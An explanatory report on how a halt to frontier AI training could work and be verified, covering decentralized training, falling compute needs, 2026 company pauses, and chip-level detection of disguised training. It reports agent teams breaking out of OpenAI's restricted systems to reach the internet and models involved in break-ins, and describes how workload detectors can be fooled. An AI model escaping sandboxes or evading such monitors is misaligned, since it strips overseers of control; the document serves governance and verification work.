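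In a training run, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all continue from the same updated model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they exchange updates several times a second, which is why developers put them in one building with very fast links.

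A home internet connection is far too slow for exchanging full updates while training a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, as an example. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one full update would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last around 5,000 years.

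Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. Each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. The sites can also compress what they send by leaving out the smallest changes. Another approach splits the model across machines, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next.

These methods cost some performance. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so the developer needs about 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, the extra compute for n sites is

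penalty = 1.5^(log n / log 8)

For 20 sites this gives about 1.8, and for 10,000 sites about 6. The second figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because separate machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back the results. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines across the internet. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If developers continue to shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, more of their work will become easier to move.

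### The largest runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several of one company's large data centres from training by volunteers over the internet. Volunteer runs have received more attention as a threat to regulation because they use no large building.

Their compute is easy to estimate with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

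A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. The table compares three recent runs with Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate compute | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times as much |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,700 times as much |
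| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times as much |

Pluralis-8B is the closest to a true volunteer effort. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained over 40 days with 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, whose owners could join and leave at any time. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster of H100s.

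According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the model of that name came from the largest training run of its kind. Anyone could take part, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few people have at home. The model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. So the best internet-trained model performs about as well as a good open model from three years earlier.

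The gap may narrow. Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, because someone has to supply the chips, and does not expect internet runs to reach the frontier this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to repeat GPT-4's training but only a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

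A more serious possibility is that a company or government links several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to enlarge single sites first. Each of these sites would be huge and easy to find. Scher and Thiergart worry more that, if an agreement banned large runs, a state might combine medium-sized sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

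Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips between them. With the penalty of 1.8, they would take about 260 days to match a run the size of Grok 4's, instead of 145 days on a single site. A well-funded state could plausibly do this. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, and why they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

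The difficulty of training across distant sites protects a halt less than the size of today's data centres suggests. It still keeps hobbyists and small companies far from the frontier. But a state that already owned enough chips could get around a rule covering only large buildings by spreading the chips across smaller ones, so the rule would have to count all of the state's chips.

### A fixed limit weakens with time

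Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through better model designs, data and training methods. A FLOP limit that keeps a dangerous capability out of reach this year may therefore allow it a few years later.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor a each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will then need

10²⁶ / aᵗ

after t years. The next table shows the result after three years, and how long 1,000 H100 chips would take to do that much computing. Today, they would need almost eight years for the full 10²⁶.

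| Yearly factor (a) | Compute needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 107 days |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 13 days |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 19 minutes |

The middle row is almost exactly the size of the Covenant-72B run. If a is 6, volunteers three years from now could train today's 10²⁶-FLOP model over the internet, using a network no larger than one they have already used.

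Estimates of *a* differ widely. The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, which covered language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a yearly factor of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

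A factor of about 6 comes from later work by Ho and others that puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. They say their estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, and the margin of error is wide. The factor of 60 comes from a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, who compared how much compute successive models from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach the same capability levels. The median across those levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average using his own weights was 60. Scher warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

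The higher figures also include gains from the later stages of training and from distillation, which works only if there is a stronger model to learn from. During a halt, existing capabilities would therefore take less and less compute to reproduce, but the compute needed for new ones would not fall in the same way until someone had trained a model that had them. A halt might also slow the search for better methods, if it kept companies from testing them at scale. Few people would expect a factor of 60 to last for three years, and the 19 minutes in the table is a good reason to doubt it.

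Even at the lowest of the three rates, a limit that nobody updated would become ineffective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel watch for models that match the best earlier results with less compute, and regularly lower the limit to account for them. The European Commission can already change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law.

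Each time the limit is lowered, the rule covers more people. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP affects a handful of companies, while one of 3.7 × 10²⁴ would also affect anyone who could use 1,000 H100s for about three and a half months, including universities and many ordinary businesses. A long halt would therefore come to resemble Ghana's problem with small mines, even if it began with a few large sites. The Interior Department's 2010 order did not have this difficulty, because deepwater drilling was still beyond the reach of ordinary people three years later.

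### Ordering a company to delete a model

A halt stops new work, but a government may also want to deal with what earlier work produced. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. It had 90 days to delete the models and send the FTC a sworn written statement that it had done so.

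The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system often flagged innocent customers, and staff followed them, searched them or accused them in front of others. A settlement in December 2023 banned the company for five years from using face recognition for security. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models based on them, tell other companies that had received them to do the same, and confirm its own deletion in a sworn statement.

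These orders show that American law can already require a company to give up a trained model. Enforcing them depends heavily on the company's honesty, because the FTC has no technical means of proving that every copy is gone. An inspector can see that the entrance to a closed mine is blocked, but finding no copy of a model on one server doesn't rule out copies on other servers or on a drive in somebody's desk. The FTC can demand records and seek penalties if it later finds that a company lied.

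A sworn statement has some force for a company whose executives could go to prison and whose employees might report them. It would have much less force for a foreign government or someone who had stolen the weights. The FTC also acted against companies it accused of breaking consumer law, so the cases provide no basis for deleting a model merely because it might be dangerous.

Developers can keep their checkpoints during a halt on training, provided that nobody can bring those files together with enough chips to continue the run. They would need the checkpoints if training were to resume. Finished models are harder to contain, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

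## What keeps running when training stops?

Engineers can save a checkpoint, end an AI training run and use the same chips for other work, often on the same day. A closed mine or a grounded aircraft, by contrast, stays idle even if its owner finds a substitute, as airlines did when they flew older planes in place of the 737 MAX.

After frontier training stops, developers could use the same chips to answer customers' requests, experiment with better training methods, or train models small enough to stay under a legal limit. They could also generate training data. A finished model writes solutions to mathematics or programming problems, a checking program removes the wrong ones, and the developer keeps the rest for a later run. Answering customers' requests helps the next frontier model mainly by funding it, while experiments, small models and stored data can improve it directly.

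American car plants, like AI chips after a training halt, could do other work when the government stopped car production in 1942. But workers needed months to clear the assembly lines and install different machine tools, and a plant building tanks could not also make cars. The government had ordered the tanks and wanted as many as it could get. A government that halted AI training would not have ordered the chips' next work, and might never find out what it was.

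When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, miners had to move, hide or sell their machines because the machines can do only one kind of calculation. An AI developer with profitable work for its chips at home has less reason to send them abroad.

### Six weeks on 100,000 chips

Suppose a halt frees a cluster of 100,000 chips for six weeks. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the rating of an H100, and the cluster achieves 40% of that in practice. Six weeks is about 3.6 million seconds, so the cluster could deliver

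10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The full cluster would deliver about seven times the compute estimated for training GPT-4. Even a tenth of it would deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, and today's methods would produce a better model than Claude 3 Opus with that compute.

The table shows what else those six weeks could pay for.

| Use of the chips | Whole cluster | A tenth of the cluster |
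|---|---|---|
| Training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 | 1 |
| Experiments of 10²¹ FLOP | 145,000 | 14,500 |
| Generated training text | 180 trillion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |

The last row assumes a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with two operations per weight. It also assumes only 10% utilisation, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training models.

On the size of the experiments, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two strong models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those innovations needed less than the computing capacity of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that in less than four days.

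No company has 145,000 good ideas to test. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large models, and Scher notes that some of the most important methods give different benefits at different scales. Researchers need larger tests to learn which small-scale results they can trust. A halt that prevented those tests would slow the research even if thousands of small experiments continued.

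### Running a model is part of training it

Part of RL consists of running the model to generate attempts. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If the program learned from every token, generation would account for a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation usually takes more than a quarter of the chips' time, because the program discards some attempts and generation uses the chips less efficiently than learning does. For INTELLECT-2, the share was about four-fifths.

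An order that banned only changes to a model's weights would leave much of this work legal. The company could keep generating and scoring attempts and store them until the halt ended. The stored attempts would lose some value, since RL works best with attempts from the current version of the model, but the good ones would still be useful as training data.

A model can also do better without any change to its weights. It is more likely to solve a hard problem if it reasons for longer before answering, though this requires more inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. He also cited evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. Anthropic still plans another large pretraining run, so it evidently expects further gains from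 pretraining, but a rule that counts only pretraining would miss the gains from longer reasoning.

Models now do some of the research as well. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. The agents write code, fix broken experiments and monitor training runs. People still set the priorities, and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up in proportion to these figures.

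METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the effect at Anthropic. It spent August to October 2026 inside the company and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches reports that METR thought around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. The 80% is quite uncertain because METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

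These agents are doing inference when they write code or plan an experiment, so a ban on training would not stop them. The company could use the chips freed from training to run more agents.

### What different bans would leave running

A government could ban pretraining, all training, or research meant to make models more capable. Each ban would allow a developer to continue different work.

| Ban | What stops | What can continue | How models could still improve |
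|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | New base models | RL on existing models, experiments, customer service | More RL and longer reasoning |
| All training | Any change to a model's weights | Customer service, research by agents, data generation | Longer reasoning and better tools, with new data and methods ready for the restart |
| Capability research | Experiments and design work meant to produce stronger models | Customer service, safety research, and large runs using known methods unless another rule forbids them | More compute applied to known methods |

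A ban on pretraining is the narrowest kind of halt. Developers that had just finished a new base model would lose little at first, because they could spend months improving it with RL. Developers about to start one would lose much more, so companies would have very different views on when the halt should begin.

A ban on all training would cover reinforcement learning but would also prevent some repairs. For example, Anthropic had to train a filter to get Fable 5 back online. Under a total ban, it would have needed an exemption, much as operators of the 737 MAX needed permission to move aircraft for repair. Without a size limit, the ban would also apply to ordinary businesses that adjust small models for their own use.

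If only capability research were banned, a developer could still use more chips to repeat a method it already knew. Scher therefore treats limits on chips and limits on research as complements, neither of which is enough alone. Under the draft agreement he analyses, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could still serve existing models. He guesses, roughly and speculatively, that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level.

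It is also hard to say which research a capability ban covers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, owed much to researchers who wanted to make models safer, but it also made language models much more useful and helped turn them into successful products. A company could honestly describe similar work as safety research, and the ban would need to specify whether that made the work exempt.

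### What companies stopped in 2026

Four voluntary pauses are the best evidence of what would keep running during a halt. They are an imperfect guide because each company could choose what to stop.

| Pause | Reason | What stopped | What continued | Length and restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face break-in and the hacking ability of its coming Astra model | RL on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, tests, other research and customer products | Two weeks, but the largest RL run restarted only on 28 August |
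| Anthropic, announced in August | Security, after break-ins by its models | Higher-risk RL environments and outside tests of hacking | RL in other environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by teams of agents | 11 days, with a restart on 1 October |
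| Anthropic, November to January | Better security for weights and better alignment, with no incident behind the decision | Pretraining of its next model | Existing products and smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, with a start planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI's first pause began with inference. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and teams then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. They moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure systems first. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued.

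OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives its restart date as 28 August and adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and required researchers to run the model only in more secure systems. OpenAI's figures show that the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models for RL fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

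OpenAI published only these percentages, but they give a rough split. If RL was using 100 chips before the restriction, about 25 were used for Astra-class models and 75 for others. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra-class models and 88 for others, so RL was using only about two fewer chips in total. Researchers also told the company they were finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on restricted work.

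This is good evidence that a developer can repurpose chips within days, although it covers one week at one company. It doesn't show that progress continued at the same rate, because a company presumably learns less about the frontier from training weaker models. The restriction also applied to only one class of model. On 20 July, OpenAI had shut down a service that many kinds of RL training relied on, and total RL compute fell sharply while teams adapted. That broader restriction left researchers with fewer places to move their work.

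OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than at any time since it began keeping track in January 2025, though by August it also had much more compute.

OpenAI's September pause was shorter but covered more kinds of work. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that internal inference and RL training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI was worried about what the models might do while running, so stopping only weight updates would not have helped.

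Some models had to run even while training was paused. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems and found that they could reach the live internet through flaws it had not known about. It fixed the flaws before training resumed, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it also barred internet access. A strict ban on running frontier models would have ruled out this test, so a halt meant to give companies time for repairs would need to exempt such tests.

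Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company announced in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and tools that a model practises with, such as a simulated computer network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step but serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

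### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

Anthropic's decision to move its next pretraining run from November to January is the closest a company has come to what many advocates of a halt want. Anthropic first disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a stock-market filing on 26 October, according to Tech Trenches, and Amodei explained the decision in an essay on 30 November. WPXI reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 3 December the plan was still to start in January, and customers could still use the current Claude models.

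Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are now following. This could slow capability work more than the delay itself, because engineers securing a data centre can't spend that time designing training runs. However, Claude could take over some of the work they leave behind.

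A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend the time and compute on their later training, in which case the delay would fit the company's normal cycle. Another reader replied that if such a public announcement were a cover story, an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which shows that product work continued but doesn't settle whether the delay was routine. Anthropic has not published figures on how it used the chips instead, and outsiders could not easily check.

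Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but exempts alignment, security and other safety work. The wait applies only to the new model, so an older Claude can continue the same capability research, and Anthropic loses only the extra speed the new model would have added. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a hypothetical figure, the company would lose a little over one day of progress in those two weeks. The loss would be greater if each new model were a much better researcher than the last, which is also when a waiting period would be most useful.

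### Cheaper to accept, weaker in effect

Other uses for the chips make a halt less expensive. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, six weeks on 100,000 chips cost about $200 million, all of which the developer would lose if the chips stood idle. If it could earn $1.50 per chip-hour by serving customers, it would recover about $150 million and lose about $50 million, not counting the cost of delaying its next model. A company with less to lose should be more willing to accept a halt and less likely to fight it in court.

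The same flexibility can reduce how much the halt slows progress. If h is the length of the halt, and s is the share of the lost progress that other work replaces, then

effective delay = h × (1 − s)

| Share of lost progress replaced (s) | Effective delay from a six-week halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 weeks |
| 0.5 | 3 weeks |
| 0.9 | About 4 days |

People who have studied Anthropic's delay disagree widely about s. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which would put s at about 0.93 to 0.95, although some of that may reflect progress at other companies. Amodei expects smaller-scale work to make up far less of the loss.

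A government could influence both effects by deciding how the freed chips may be used, as it did with the car plants. It could let developers serve existing models to outside customers, which would recover much of the cost while adding little to frontier research. It could also reserve some chips for safety work, which would have plenty of use for them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Large capability experiments would remain banned, since allowing them would save the company money by undoing much of the delay.

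An order to halt training would be too broad if it permitted all inference. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic now use their companies' models heavily, so the order would have to treat a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet differently from an agent that is designing the next training run inside the company.

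## How could an outsider tell that training has stopped?

An inspector can check a grounded fleet from the airport fence. A closed mine is harder to check, because the inspector has to look for lorries, fresh ore and miners arriving for a shift. Electricity use is a poor guide, since the owner may have to keep the pumps running to stop the tunnels from flooding.

Almost nothing visible at a data centre shows whether training has stopped, because the site draws power and gives off heat whether its chips are training the next model or answering customers. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August 2026, the number of chips doing RL barely fell, so an electricity meter would hardly have registered the change.

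A very large pretraining run does leave one outward sign, which is that the site's power use repeatedly rises and falls. This happens because the chips all compute at the same time and then all wait while they exchange results. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. But an outsider would need close measurements of the power supply to notice the swings, and operators have good reason to smooth them out because they can strain the grid.

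### What Anthropic's evaluators can see

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run shows how little the public can check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when the run begins. The newsletter still believes that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk. That is some evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show whether the company is keeping to it.

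METR's staff are the outsiders best placed to know whether training has stopped. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

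Those limits might not stop METR from verifying a pause. A frontier pretraining run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and dozens of people work on it. Someone with an employee's view of the company would probably notice one, though Anthropic has not said whether METR can see the full list of jobs on its clusters.

Telling the public is harder, because Anthropic treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could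 still publish its main conclusions freely.

METR could confirm a pause by publishing only a short conclusion, such as "no pretraining run above this size began before January", without revealing any method. Readers would then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. The November assessment does not confirm a pause, because METR's work for it ended on 29 October, before the run was due to start. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay names no one who checks that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research.

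The companies choose who reviews them, which also raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. CNA reports that Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. The newsletter thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that even the promise of employee-like access has been partly scaled back, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

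Nuclear power has a stronger arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, as Scher notes. They work for the regulator, so a plant's owner cannot pick them or edit their reports. Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, and a government that ordered a halt could insist on choosing them.

### Finding the chips, then checking their work

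Evaluators can observe only the company that gives them access. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to guard against cheating by a highly skilled and well-funded government, which is the case Scher and Thiergart consider. They propose locating the AI chips, ruling out data centres that could not support a large training run, and then verifying that the remaining sites are not being used for one.

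Inspectors could begin locating chips today by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer returns within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres of cable away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner. The method depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and someone who extracted the key could use it to answer from a different device. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the method would need more secure chips than those on sale when they wrote.

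Because developers can train across several sites at once, inspectors may not be able to set aside many of the smaller ones.

For the sites that remain, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". The owner keeps a record of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the unexplained chip-hours could not add up to a banned run. At the speed used earlier for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so inspectors would need to account for just over two-thirds of them to rule out such a run.

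| Chips covered | Period | Chip-hours available | Share that inspectors must verify to rule out 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 days | 216 million | 68% |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 876 million | 92% |
| 2 million | 1 year | 17.5 billion | 99.6% |

The required share rises with the length of the halt and the number of chips that could work together. A 90-day halt at one site is therefore much easier to verify than a year-long halt across a country. A lower limit on training would also raise the share.

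Inspectors could check the record by, for example, repeating part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. This requires the developer's code and data, so Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which they call "a tall order".

Limiting the connections between chips would reveal much less about the developer's work. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. If the group produces 100,000 tokens per second for customers, at four bytes each, it sends out only 0.4 megabytes per second, so a limit of 10 megabytes per second would be ample. A full training update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than two days to pass through that connection. Ordinary training needs a new update at every step, and a large run takes many thousands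 of steps. A group of 128 H100s training on its own would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The limit has to be tight because developers can compress training updates and exchange them less often. It also would not stop the group from generating attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, because those can be sent out as text, just like answers to customers.

A more ambitious proposal, called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would fit a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work without showing the memory to inspectors. It could also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If someone tried to tamper with the device, its enclosure would destroy the chip.

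The table compares these methods with two others that Scher and Thiergart discuss.

| Method | What it measures | What it could reveal | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | The number of chips and their movements | Chips missing from a declared site | Inspectors enter the building but need no code | Available now |
| Location signals | How quickly a chip answers | Roughly where the chip is | Low, with no visit | Needs more secure chips |
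| Repeating part of a job | Whether the result matches the record | False entries in the record | High, because the job uses private code and data | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Classifying work | Power use or other signals from a chip | Training declared as something else | Low to moderate, depending on the sensor | Experimental |
| Connection limits | Data entering and leaving a group of chips | Traffic above the limit, which also makes large runs inefficient | Inspectors need access to equipment but no code | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
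| Secure processors | Memory contents and connections | Work that does not match its description | Changes the hardware but could keep its contents private | One version estimated in 2024 to need under two years of design and testing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Secret projects and false records | Depends on the questions | Available now |

Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the verification approaches they studied needed years of research. But they think countries could verify many agreements soon if they were willing to admit inspectors, because access can often replace technology. In June 2026, Scher still listed methods for verifying chip use among those that need significant research.

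### Telling training from inference

Scher and Thiergart expected that a skilled cheater would make it hard to tell from a chip's power use what kind of work it was doing. Later experiments have been more encouraging, at least on small systems.

Training updates the weights at every step and inference never does, so the two use power differently. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested whether this difference is visible in the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200, a later version of the H100. The experimenters used a probe that sampled the current 10 million times a second to record 930 five-second traces from 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

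Their program sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1, averaged over the three classes. The weight update seemed to make training especially easy to recognise.

They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. A strengthened detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even though it had not learned from examples of the disguise being tested. It did less well against the fourth. The weakest result matters more for a halt than the average, because a real violator would have good reason to look for the disguise that works best.

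The experiment also involved one chip. Inspectors at a data centre would need to measure thousands of chips, or show that the method still works when they measure the current supplying many chips at once. A probe outside the chip has the advantage of not relying on the owner's software, whereas the owner could falsify the chip's own readings.

Those internal readings are easier to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used them to teach a program to recognise training. The data comprised more than 1,400 records and over 100 hours of readings from 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs that did not involve machine learning. The experimenters had disguised 59 of the training jobs as something else. An earlier system called WAVE had identified inference jobs with 87–93% accuracy, but its detailed measurements added 1,200–5,300% to the running time.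 A one-hour job would take at least 13 hours, which is too slow for routine use in a data centre.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) measured how long a chip took to do small tasks. Other work on the chip changes the timing, so delays can show that the chip is busy even if its built-in readings are unreliable. This is useful if a halt requires the chip to be idle, but less useful if the chip may still be used to serve customers.

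Inspectors may not need to identify every job from scratch. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers workloads that the owner has declared, which suits compute accounting because the inspector has a specific claim to test. But even a perfect classifier would label the generation of RL attempts, which is part of training, as inference.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

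Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. Let f be the fraction of chips doing banned work, d the probability that a check on one of them succeeds, and n the number of checks. Each check then has a probability of fd of finding a violation, and the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips were misused, 300 perfect checks would find a violation 95% of the time. If each check had a 50% chance of recognising banned work, that figure would fall to 78%.

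| Share misused (f) | Success of each check (d) | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 78% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 14% | About 6,000 |

The formula assumes that inspectors sample from all the chips. If a government keeps a secret data centre, checking more chips at the declared sites will not reveal it.

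It also assumes that the checks are independent. Checking more chips solves the problem if d is 0.5 because readings are noisy, but not if the inspectors recognise only half of the possible disguises. In that case, a violator who has found one of the others will pass every time. The experiments with disguised training therefore matter more than the headline accuracy. The checks also work only if the owner has no time to change a chip's work after learning that the inspectors have chosen it.

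The smallest f worth catching depends on the number of chips. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% is 1,000 chips, which would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Across 20 such sites, 1% is 20,000 chips, which would need about 145 days, or 260 with the penalty estimated earlier for training across 20 sites.

False alarms add to inspectors' work. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags 3% of permitted jobs. In a sample of 300 chips, three of them misused, it would produce about nine false alarms, so most of the flagged owners would be innocent. Inspectors would need a second, more intrusive check, such as looking at the code, before they accused anyone.

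### Why research is harder to check

Research needs far fewer chips than a frontier run. About half of the innovations in the study that Scher cites needed less than 10²¹ FLOP, which is around 700 hours on one H100. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 100,000 times as much. An inspector looking for research therefore cannot ignore a machine with eight chips, as one looking for a frontier run could. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small worldwide.

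An outsider can monitor the researchers, because few people can advance frontier AI. One rough estimate puts their number in the tens of thousands, with a plausible minimum of a few thousand. A government can interview that many people or reward those who report violations. But once AI agents can do most of the research, someone with a capable model and some unmonitored chips may not need human experts.

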